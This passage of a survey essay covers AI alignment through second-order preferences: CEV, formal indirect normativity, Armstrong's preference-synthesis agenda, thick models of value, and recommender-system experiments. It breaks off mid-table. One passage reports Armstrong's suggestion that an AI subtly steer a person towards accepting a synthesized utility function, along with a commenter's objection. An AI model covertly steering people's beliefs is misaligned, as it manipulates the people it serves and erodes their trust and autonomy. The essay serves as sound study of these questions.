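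Suppose his desires for beer, peanuts and warm weather together give him a welfare of −6. He also wants, with strength 10, to be badly off, meaning he wants his welfare to be negative. This leads to a contradiction whether the desire is satisfied or frustrated. If it is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, which is positive, so the desire is not satisfied. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, which is negative, so the desire is satisfied.

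Skow credits Heathwood with a version of the problem that needs no theory of welfare, in which a person's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied. The simple theory also gives no consistent result for two people if A's only desire is that B be well off and B's only desire is that A be badly off.

One way out is to deny that anyone can have such desires. A desire divides possible worlds into those the person wants and those he does not, and these desires cannot do so consistently. A man may sincerely say that he wants to be badly off, but on this view he must want something else, such as the frustration of his first-order desires. The man tired of examining himself may really want all his other desires about desires not to count, which causes no contradiction.

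But this has an odd consequence. Suppose a man who wants with strength 10 to be badly off is eating peanuts, which he wants with strength 20. His welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, and there is no contradiction. As he loses his appetite, his desire for peanuts falls below 10 and the contradiction appears. He would have to stop wanting to be badly off at that moment, although he notices only that he is less hungry. Skow also finds it hard to accept that a man full of self-loathing cannot want what he says he wants.

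Skow's own solution is to allow desires to be partly satisfied. For example, let w be the man's welfare, and suppose his desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree r = −w/10, where 1 is complete satisfaction and −1 is complete frustration. If his welfare is also w = 10r − 6, then w = −3 and r = 0.3, so he is somewhat badly off and his desire to be badly off is partly satisfied.

An AI could likewise give desires partial weight. If the self-excluding desire has weight s, then s = 1 − s, so it gets half weight. But partial weights make the conflict between discipline and spontaneity worse. If these two desires have weights d and p, then d = 1 − p and p = 1 − d, so any two weights that add up to 1 are stable, and the AI has infinitely many possible answers instead of two.

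Skow notes that theories of idealised desire may avoid the paradox, because a person who thought clearly might not want to be badly off. Clear thought might also end the conflict between discipline and spontaneity, but nothing guarantees this.

### Starting from the present self

Yudkowsky wrote that an AI cannot find out what "wise" means by asking how a wiser person would define it. That would be circular, because the AI would need the definition to find such a person. It can instead ask how a person's present self would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. It can then make the person wiser by that definition, ask again, and track the growing distance from the starting point. The answers may eventually stop changing.

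This makes each step well defined, but does not ensure that the process settles. In the case of discipline and spontaneity, the answers alternate if the AI starts by counting both desires. If different orders lead to different stable answers, there is spread. A desire that excludes itself is a clear case of muddle. By Yudkowsky's principle, the AI should not guess in either situation. This is safer than an arbitrary choice, but it does not help the people who are most divided about what they want to want.

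Approval by the person who comes out of a process of improvement is too weak a test of that process. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could come to regard the brainwashing as "seeing the light". Letting the actual person choose the process avoids this problem, but he may be torn about that too, or choose badly. Giving him the choice also gives his desires about his desires authority over his other desires, and Carlsmith, like Watson before him, asks what justifies that authority.

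Having an idealised self check the reasoning does not end the problem, because another self could check that one. If ten copies of a person spent a thousand years approving each step of his reasoning, it is hard to say why that should be enough, rather than a hundred copies or a million years.

### Attempts to make the procedure exact

Yudkowsky's proposal is an example of indirect normativity, a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity*, this approach specifies an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the author would judge it "after an idealized process of reflection", and the difficulty lies in defining that process.

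The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define it mathematically. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, did not think he had an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He did think he had given the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences". His construction has three steps:

1. Define a mathematical model of one person's brain, using data from brain scans.
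2. Place this simulated person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and let him think for a very long time.
3. Let him produce a number, by any calculation he chooses, and give the AI the goal of making that number as large as possible.

The simulated person can make the number depend on what the AI does in the real world, and so reward whatever he has concluded is good. The AI does not have to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to calculate. An AI could still form reasonable beliefs about the goal, as people do about each other's judgements.

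The construction has no rule about which of the person's desires should count. The simulated person decides that as he goes along, so the problem of circularity becomes a question about where his thinking leads. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the answer may depend on whose brain the designers use, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even hunger is a problem, because a hungry person thinks less clearly and is less generous, but someone who could never be hungry might lose some sympathy for those who are.

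In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one critic feared that a person alone for a hundred years would grow resentful and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the simulated person could create a pleasant environment and a community to work with. Critics objected that the person would then have to govern a new society and keep its values from drifting, and that the available pleasures might be a permanent distraction. Christiano accepted that the person's values could change in other ways. For example, someone who discovered that they existed only in a hypothetical situation would probably change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

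Another objection in the discussion is that a definition can be exact without being useful. Suppose the designers replace the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original data. The definition could still specify the same goal by including a search through all possible data for the scans. Torturing people would be just as bad by that goal, but the AI could not work this out from the definition. It might have the same trouble with the original scans, at least until it was powerful enough to form a usable model of the brain.

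In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson define a goal for an AI without simulating a brain separately from its surroundings. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A real person receives a computer file containing a question and later saves an answer. The formal goal specifies how to locate that file in a mathematical description of the universe, replace its question with a different one, and find the answer the person would then have given. The new question might ask for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The AI interprets the answer as mathematics and tries to choose an action with a high score.

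Leake and Persson give formulas for most of these steps, but they assume some of the hardest parts. They assume a set of possible world states and a rule for how one state leads to others, and only sketch how a quantum computer program could supply them. They need a code that people can compute but a superintelligent AI cannot. They also have not settled how to combine the scores if the AI finds several candidates for the original file. Above all, they leave the person who answers to decide what makes an action good.

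The restatement on Arbital describes CEV as too difficult a goal for anyone's first attempt at a very capable AI. It recommends starting with a system that performs a limited task and turning to CEV once the immediate danger has passed.

### Whether different paths lead to the same place

The answerer in any of these schemes might reach different conclusions if he learned the same things in a different order. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who hears that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. After reading it, he would be glad he had, but for now he regards it as a kind of brainwashing. If his idealised desires determine what is valuable for him, no independent fact can show whether he should read it.

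The problem gets worse as the idealised self becomes more alien. Carlsmith describes a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors for reasons the actual Carlsmith cannot understand. He could create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and this self warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Yudkowsky's rule about distance gives him good reason not to build the mirrors. But the rule treats warnings like the one about the puppies as strong, so it protects people less well from prohibitions they cannot understand than from commands they cannot understand.

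Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different self-consistent results, and did not mind as long as each led to a "Nice Place to Live". This is reasonable if the results are all good by our present standards, but then we are relying on those standards to decide part of what he wanted extrapolation to decide. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reproduces a remark in which he explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, and keep options open elsewhere. He did not intend the word as a prediction that those wishes would agree.

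Partial agreement among a person's possible idealised selves may be enough for some purposes. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his would want to torture cats or devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can safely regard both as mistakes. Arbital takes a similar approach to a person who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could ask him to choose from all three at once, or explain that his preferences are circular and ask what he would like it to do. It could also let him choose his own toppings and just make sure the pizza is not poisonous.

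A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, apparently Christiano, suggests idealising a person in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next. The early steps would deal with urgent problems such as the risk of extinction, to give people time to think. This is a better test than approval after the fact, and Carlsmith finds it reasonable. But a person who approves of every step may still reach a result his original self would have hated. The commenter concedes that even simple early steps could shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

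The disagreement about convergence continues. The wiki entry lists an April 2026 post titled "Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad". That claim is plausible only if more knowledge and reflection would greatly change what Putin wants, or if his deeper wishes already resemble other people's. The entry also lists a December 2025 post by Roger Dearnaley that proposes evolutionary psychology as an alternative basis for an AI's values.

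Combining many people's volitions adds further difficulties. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, and thought that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. But bargaining can give too much power to people who want to do harm. A 2023 addition to the Arbital page credits Thomas Cederborg with an objection to negotiations in which a random person becomes dictator if the parties fail to agree. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, and the rest would create a heaven worth 1 to each person. An ordinary person's expected value without an agreement is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That person would do better to accept an outcome worth 0, so the 1 per cent could demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm.

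### Overriding what people want now

An AI that acts on a person's extrapolated volition may do something he now objects to. Yudkowsky thought that human helpers should not do this, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too eager to interfere. In his view, if the person has heard the helper's argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. But Yudkowsky did not think that a powerful AI would be helping someone if it explained that his wish would kill him and then granted it anyway.

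People's disapproval of a possible future is not a reliable sign that it would be wrong. Yudkowsky notes that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have been repelled by interracial marriage. If they could have vetoed the future, they might have prevented much of what we now consider progress. He still considered appointing a "Last Judge", whose only power would be to look at the predicted outcome and either let the AI proceed or stop it.

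*On The Formal Definition of Alignment* proposes a stricter limit: an AI may give a person facts, valid inferences and plans, but only the person may change his values. A smoker who understood the risks and still wanted a cigarette could have one, even if his extrapolated volition were to refuse it. A commenter suggests that this amounts to CEV. The author answers that CEV could override a person's current preferences, which the proposal forbids. The commenter replies that the AI would still look ahead on people's behalf, and that the proposal allows an exception for extremely dangerous values.

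The two proposals differ in what they let an AI override, but it is hard to keep a superintelligent adviser from changing people's values. It would have to choose which of many true facts to mention, and could probably predict how each would affect the smoker. The author wants discussions of values to be symmetric, so that the person and the AI are about equally likely to change their minds. That would be difficult when the AI is far better at arguing.

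Carlsmith would treat idealised selves as advisers whom a person may ignore. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replies that the friend could simply reject that self, even if every reasonable method of idealisation led to it. This preserves the friend's freedom, but a designer would still have to tell the AI what to do when the friend rejects the advice. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes starting instead from the preferences and meta-preferences that people already have.

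## Learning a person's preferences about preferences

In 2019 Armstrong set out a research agenda for combining a person's existing preferences, of every order, into one utility function for an AI system. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an AI system infers what people want from what they do. The AI does most of the inference, but its designers have to supply the right assumptions. Armstrong had already helped to prove that no such system can infer preferences without them.

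### Why behaviour is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, and it turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what the person does in every situation. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

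Any reward function will do, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. For a man who smokes whenever he can, at least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest value | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses the action with the lowest value | −1 | 0 |
| Smokes whatever the values are | 0 | 0 |

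Watching him for longer would not help, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation, but that does not resolve this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Applying a planner to a reward function yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra instructions are enough to build each of the three pairs in the table from the policy, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be. A realistic account of the smoker would also have to specify how strongly each of his biases affects him, so it would probably need a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic account is more complex, and they call this a conjecture. They do show that reversing both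 the planner and the reward function adds very little length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a realistic account from its opposite.

The most common model of imperfect choice has the same ambiguity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this model makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U is expected utility and β measures how rational the person is. If he smokes on 73 per cent of evenings, the model fits equally well with a β of 1 and smoking worth 1 more to him than abstaining, or with a β of −1 and smoking worth 1 less. Researchers avoid the second reading by assuming that β is not negative.

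Second-order preferences add another unknown, M, the smoker's ranking of the preferences he could have. Suppose the planner takes both R and M as inputs. Whatever M is, a planner that ignores it can produce the same policy. A contented smoker and one who smokes despite a wish to stop that he endorses can therefore behave identically.

The second smoker's policy already includes everything he says, including that he wants to stop, as well as every treatment he books and every packet he throws away. A contented smoker who wants to please his wife could say and do the same things, and make the same choices of menu.

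People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this agreement by assumptions that people share but did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which reward functions are likely.

### What could separate the two smokers

One such assumption is that people tell the truth about their wishes when they have nothing to gain by lying. If that is true, a smoker who says in an anonymous survey that he wants to stop probably does want to, unless he has deceived himself.

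Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a broader assumption called resource rationality, which treats many apparently irrational choices as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. A system that makes this assumption can allow for mistakes, and gives more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. Researchers have built models of this kind that infer people's goals from failed plans and mistaken reasoning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the approach may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found, because it limits the planners an AI has to consider. They are less confident about a 2019 proposal by Shah and colleagues to learn people's biases along with their preferences, because it is hard to ensure that the system learns the right biases without some limit on what they can be.

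Suppose the smoker lights up when he is tired or in a hurry, but books a treatment after thinking about it all weekend. If we assume resource rationality, the booking is the better guide to what he wants. But the assumption would give the wrong answer for someone like Larry, who has had years to think about his desire for his neighbour and has judged it by the standards he grew up with. Armstrong and Mindermann expected it to be extremely difficult to explain human biases as efficient uses of computation, and thought the attempt would wrongly treat human goals as roughly those of evolution.

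Another way to separate the smokers is to examine the internal process that produces their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, which only four tens could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and calling is rational under both.

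If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Even then, we would be assuming that the variables mean what their names suggest. Nobody has labelled the variables in the smoker's brain, so to tell whether he objects to his craving, an observer would first have to find out which brain states represent the craving and which represent an objection to it.

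### Partial preferences

Armstrong's agenda takes this second route. Its basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison that a person makes in their mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Each partial preference has a weight that represents its strength. Armstrong acknowledges that he is making a normative assumption in taking a person's preferences to consist of these comparisons.

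A person is aware of very few such comparisons at any moment, so the AI has to work out how he would answer questions he has not considered. Armstrong restricts the AI to "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that would not put the person in an unusual state of mind, because a longer conversation could create the preference the AI was trying to discover. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where familiar words may stop applying. For example, a person who prefers "natural" products may really care about health, tradition or pollution, which are easier to recognise in a strange environment than naturalness is.

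Many meta-preferences get around the restriction because they are conditional. *conditional meta preferences* gives the example of someone who would want to accept a philosophical position if he heard a very convincing argument for it. An AI that fully honored this wish could change almost anything about him by choosing the argument. Armstrong therefore accepts a conditional preference only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, could meet its condition.

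It is still unclear how an AI would find partial preferences in a brain. Armstrong suggests looking for internal variables that reliably predict things in the outside world, as a thought about money might predict the presence of money. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that we lack a principled account of what the AI's concepts should match, and that designers cannot always put off providing one. Another critic asked how a machine could extend a preference for happy conscious minds to every possible physical system, when nobody knows which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not do this.

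### Combining preferences of different orders

Once the AI has the partial preferences, it looks for a utility function that fits them as closely as possible. Armstrong works through the calculation in *Full toy model for preference learning*, using a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the cube bin to one in the egg bin with a weight of 20. It also prefers a cube in the cube bin to one on the floor, and one on the floor to one in the egg bin, each with a weight of 12. No utility function can match all three weights, because the two smaller ones add up to 24, not 20.

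*toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* gives the rule for compromise. If the robot prefers H to G with weight w, the utility function U should make U(H) − U(G) close to w, and heavier preferences matter more. In this example, the best U minimises the sum of

w × [w − (U(H) − U(G))]².

With the floor at 0, the cube bin gets a utility of 10.46 and the egg bin −10.46. The difference between each bin and the floor shrinks from 12 to 10.46, and the difference between the two bins grows from 20 to 20.92. The robot's preferences about eggs are each 3 units weaker, and the same rule gives a utility of 8.60 for putting an egg in the right bin.

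Meta-preferences act on the weights before the AI fits the utility function. The robot has a meta-preference, with weight 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. This meta-preference lowers each weight for cubes by 1 and raises each weight for eggs by 1, which brings the two utilities to 9.84 and 9.22. A second meta-preference, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. Two of the robot's preferences, with weights of 2 and 1, involve a conveyor belt instead. Subtracting 2 from each weight removes both preferences, so here the meta-preference works as a veto.

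The same procedure can represent the smoker. Suppose his liking for cigarettes favours smoking tonight with a weight of 5, and his concern for his lungs favours abstaining with a weight of 3. The table shows what happens if he also has a meta-preference against his liking for cigarettes.

| Weight of the meta-preference | Remaining weight of the liking | Utility of smoking minus utility of abstaining |
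|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |

The smoker keeps smoking if he only mildly wishes he didn't like it, but stops if the wish is strong. Armstrong intends this result because he thinks a vague wish to live up to some standard should not overrule a deep love for someone. But as in Bruckner's single ordering, a strong enough craving would outweigh the unwilling addict's wish to be rid of it.

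The result also depends on how the AI divides up preferences. If it splits the smoker's liking for cigarettes into five separate pleasures with a weight of 1 each, such as the taste and the break from work, a meta-preference with a weight of 1 removes them all. If it instead treats the liking as one preference with a weight of 5, the same meta-preference removes only a fifth of it. Armstrong expects machine learning to group similar preferences, perhaps with guidance from the person's meta-preferences.

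Filling gaps in a set of preferences can create new ones. The robot has no preference between an egg on the conveyor belt and an egg on the floor, but it dislikes seeing eggs move along the belt. To put everything on one scale, the procedure sets the average value of each group of outcomes to zero. An egg at the start of the belt gets a utility of 2, so the robot prefers it to an egg on the floor. Armstrong calls the values "very odd". The robot's second meta-preference happens to remove them, but a person might have no meta-preference that corrects such a mistake.

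People can also have preferences about the procedure. The robot could want uncertain preferences to count for less, for instance by reducing each weight by its standard deviation. How much this wish changes the final utility function depends on its weight relative to the standard procedure's default weight, which the robot does not choose.

Armstrong prevents circular references by letting each meta-preference refer only to those below it in an ordering. This excludes preferences such as a person's wish that none of his meta-preferences count, which Armstrong lists as an unsolved problem. He worries more about a common one, the urge to reject any account of what we want because a machine produced it. He suggests, among other things, involving the person in constructing the account and, if the designers are confident that the result is safe, subtly steering him towards accepting it. A commenter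 replied that people who discovered the steering would trust the AI less and rebel more.

The finished utility function represents the person much as he is now, unlike an extrapolated volition. The procedure removes preferences that rest on factual errors, but Armstrong accepts that a bigoted or selfish person will get a bigoted or selfish utility function. For example, it would remove a smoker's preference for light cigarettes if that preference rests on the mistaken belief that they are safe, but it would leave cigarette preferences in place for a smoker who knows the risks and is glad to want cigarettes.

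### Armstrong's film ranking

In January 2020 Armstrong tried to combine his own preferences by ranking ten *Star Wars* films. He began with the comparisons he was sure of, putting *The Empire Strikes Back* at the top and *The Phantom Menace* at the bottom. He compared the rest on whatever criteria seemed relevant, such as characters, story and emotional effect, and then adjusted the order to remove cycles. He ranked pairs he could not separate as ties or near-ties.

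Armstrong reported that this ranking had not existed in his head until he constructed it, and that he would have produced a substantially different one at another time or in another mood. He could have put *Rogue One* in several places, depending on whether he emphasised its exciting story or its emotional effect. He took this as evidence for the view behind his research agenda, that people construct their preference orderings and could do so in more than one way. But he ranked the films only once and did not try to be systematic. His prediction that his ranking would vary with time and mood is plausible, but he did not measure whether it did. He was also testing a theory he had designed himself.

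His meta-preferences gave him more trouble. He identified three possible ones: he did not want his preferences to go in a circle, he preferred criteria that he could defend, and he wanted to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was not a bad film. Because of the second, he ranked *The Rise of Skywalker* equal to *A New Hope*; he really liked it but felt unable to justify putting it higher. The third had no effect, since *Revenge of the Sith* lost every comparison with the films outside its own trilogy.

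Armstrong doubted whether all three were meta-preferences, and concluded that if the category was unclear, his agenda needed work. By definition, only the wish to avoid cycles is clearly a second-order preference, because it is about the pattern of his own preferences. The wish to defend *Revenge of the Sith* is about a film's reputation. The preference for defensible criteria could be about which films he likes or only about which ranking he publishes, and he knew he would publish this one. An AI that treated this preference as second-order might lower his liking for *The Rise of Skywalker* even if he only wanted to avoid an argument.

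### Generators and patches

The smoker's wish to stop is just as hard to define. Charlie Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* describes three things it could mean. The smoker might take a pill that would stop him from smoking. He might have the feelings and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit. Or, if he were training a very powerful AI, he might edit its code so that it did not count smoking among his real preferences. Steiner thinks these share a pattern but no essence. A person can also have some of them without the others. For example, a man could complain about his habit for years and refuse the pill, yet be horrified to learn that an AI planned to supply him with cigarettes forever.

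Steiner distinguishes two ways for an AI to handle the endless series of higher-order preferences. In the *generator* approach, each level produces the level below it. One mind produces all the levels, so the AI looks for a fixed point, a model of the person that would approve of itself. In the *patch* approach, which Steiner prefers, the AI starts with a model of first-order preferences and treats the higher levels as corrections to it. These corrections should shrink quickly, and they can come from different parts of the model.

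For example, suppose the smoker's liking for cigarettes has a weight of 5. His wish to be rid of it subtracts 3, but he also thinks he is too hard on himself, which adds 1 back. If each further correction is a third as large as the one before and in the opposite direction, the weight settles at 2.75, and the AI could stop after three or four levels with little effect on the result. If every correction were as large as the last, the weight would alternate between 5 and 2 forever, and the result would depend on where the AI stopped. Whether people's higher-order preferences shrink is an empirical question, though Stanovich's view that most people rarely go beyond three levels gives some reason to hope they do.

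A generator has a different weakness, because a model's preferences can fit its own second-order preferences and still be nothing like those of the person it started from. Steiner compares a person's changes to water flowing downhill. The water may stop in a nearby lake, where the person has become a little more consistent but is still recognisable, or it may run to the sea, where many different people would end up alike. Steiner admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a single decision can change someone abruptly.

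Steiner illustrates a patch by imagining that we ask a trained AI system for its representation of what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished they were. The system would adjust its picture of human wants using what it had learned about self-improvement, rather than simulating anyone's growth. People do something similar when they say what a better person would do without first becoming one. This is far easier than extrapolating a mind, but the system would rely on common ideas about self-improvement, which might not suit a particular smoker. Armstrong's procedure is also closer to a patch, because it uses meta-preferences to adjust the weights of preferences the AI has already found.

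### Reasons behind a ranking

Armstrong knows that human preferences are very far from being a utility function. He wants to build one from them because utility functions are more likely to stay stable when an agent modifies itself and are easier to transfer from one situation to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong starting point. A preference for one thing over another may be a disposition to choose it, a greater liking for it or a considered judgement in its favour, and in each case the ranking leaves out the reason for the preference.

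An AI can know a person's preferences, and their preferences about those preferences, without knowing the reasons for them. Two smokers can have the same rankings at both levels even if one objects only to the effects of his taste for cigarettes and the other objects to the taste itself. An AI that knew only those rankings could not predict which smoker a harmless cigarette would satisfy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value separately, commensurates these evaluations (weighs them against each other as far as possible), and then decides. A smoker outside a bar might rate a cigarette highly for companionship and badly for health, and give companionship more weight than he would at home. The model allows a more exact description of his wish. He may only want to stop letting companionship outweigh health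 whenever he goes out, without valuing companionship any less or health any more.

The second stage can also leave a gap in a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where he is at severe risk of poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom. He may prefer neither without regarding them as equally good. A utility function must give each option a number, so it turns the gap into a preference or an exact tie, much as Armstrong's procedure did with the eggs on the conveyor belt. Alternatives include giving each option a separate score for each value, or a range instead of a single number.

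These additions make the identification problem harder because an observer now has to infer several evaluations, a way of weighing them and a rule for deciding, all from the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may not provide enough information, and suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for words such as "helpful" and "honest". Human writing is full of judgements about other people's motives, so it could also provide some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. But it would also introduce common prejudices, such as the belief that every smoker secretly wants to stop.

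The three-stage model is only a framework, and it does not specify how a person weighs his values or when the weighing should fail. It also leaves open what an AI should do for someone whose values change in a way that better information cannot explain. For such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align the AI with standards that everyone with a stake in the matter negotiates for a social role, such as that of a good assistant.

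### Thick models of value

Economists and philosophers have used meta-preferences to separate a person's real values from addictions and passing impulses. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this distinction always depends on ideas from outside the theory of preference, such as what counts as full information or which conditions make a choice unreliable. It also argues that these methods can at best exclude distorted preferences, and don't show what the remaining ones are for.

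They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. A model might do this in four ways:

- It could require a value to be part of living well, and exclude anything that is merely a means, such as acquiring wealth.
- It could require a connection with real situations and practices, for example that someone has accepted the value as justifying an action.
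- It could test values for a basic kind of fitness, such as remaining useful from many points of view, as honesty does.
- It could ask whether a new value improves on an old one by correcting an error or an omission. If honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the listener may explain when each should come first.

The most developed example comes from Klingefjord and colleagues, who had a language model interview people about difficult cases, including how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. They define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". The interviews therefore focused on what people would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether it was kind or supportive. Asking for preferences would divide people into those who want ChatGPT to recommend an abortion and those who do not, and asking for statements of value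 might produce slogans such as "pro-life".

Unlike a second-order ranking, a model like this can record that someone values health in order to be there for his children, or that bowing is a way of showing respect. It can also record whether a change of mind corrected an oversight or came from social pressure, while a ranking shows only that the preferences changed.

The boundaries are much less exact. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions, but a smoker may pay attention to companionship, ritual and the end of a good meal every time he lights a cigarette. He could sincerely call these part of living well, and the model needs a further judgement about whether he has described a value or an addiction. That judgement comes from outside his own preferences, which is the same objection Edelman and colleagues raise to meta-preferences. They reply that they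 take a stance openly. The tests for improvement are also informal. Huckleberry Finn could regard his sympathy for Jim as correcting an omission in what he had learned about right and wrong, or as an error that honesty ought to correct. Edelman and colleagues describe the field as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

A list of a person's values can also miss their second-order preferences. Two smokers might care equally about health, companionship and their children, and pay attention to the same things when someone offers them a cigarette. One may still wish he did not want it, while the other has no such wish. An AI that knew all their values would still have to ask each of them whether he wished to be free of the craving.

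## Recommender systems and assistants that aim at endorsed preferences

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in a social media feed, infer people's preferences mostly from engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Someone who watches gambling videos every night therefore gets more of them, whether or not he wants to break the habit. Several research groups have measured what changes when a system relies instead on what people say they want, or would ideally want.

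### Why more viewing can leave a user worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. They assume the platform, like the host, only wants to please. Any harm in their model therefore comes from misreading what people do, and would occur even without advertising.

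The user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and watches one video after another. While she is interested, each video is worth v on average to her reflective side, but to watch it she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, her interest continues with probability q. Once it ends, she would like to leave, but each video has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive side, and if it does, she watches the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

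Her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and impulse then keeps her for another p/(1 − p). The expected length of a visit, T, and its expected value to her reflective side, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

She knows her weakness, so she stays away if S would be negative. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that her interest lasts five videos.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos per visit | Value of the visit |
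|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximises viewing will choose a moreishness of five sixths. At that level, the user watches twice as many videos as she would with no impulsive side, and gains nothing by visiting. If the platform raises moreishness any further, she suddenly quits after a long period in which her engagement only rose.

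The platform could also have doubled her viewing by making videos that hold her interest longer. With q = 0.9 and no moreishness, she again watches ten videos, but the visit is worth 10 to her. Nobody can tell from the length of her visits which of the two changes the platform made.

Videos with more impulsive appeal can also be better, as when v = 2 + 0.8p. In that case, she gets the most value from her visits when p is 0.5. That value is 6 units, compared with 5 when p is zero. Maximising her viewing would raise p to about 0.9, where she watches more than 13 videos and again gains nothing.

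Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the user's actual ones. That would be a poor assumption for an anxious student who thinks every minute away from her books is wasted. She would set W so high that almost any rest counted as a loss. Both sides' preferences are also first-order, because they concern watching and leaving. A woman can regret staying up until two watching videos without wishing she liked them less.

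### Recommending what people would ideally want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built one algorithm to recommend what people actually want to read and another to recommend what they would ideally want to read. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles and asked two questions about each: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They then trained models to predict both answers for ten of the articles from people's reactions to the other 42.

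In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts, and each received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the "actual" algorithm, the "ideal" algorithm or a random choice. Both algorithms did better than the random choice on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms would have picked different articles. For example, the "ideal" algorithm was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" one was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. Participants had to read the recommended article, even if they had said they would rather risk getting a different one. Apart from the first and last rows, the table shows averages on seven-point scales.

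| Outcome | "Actual" algorithm | "Ideal" algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
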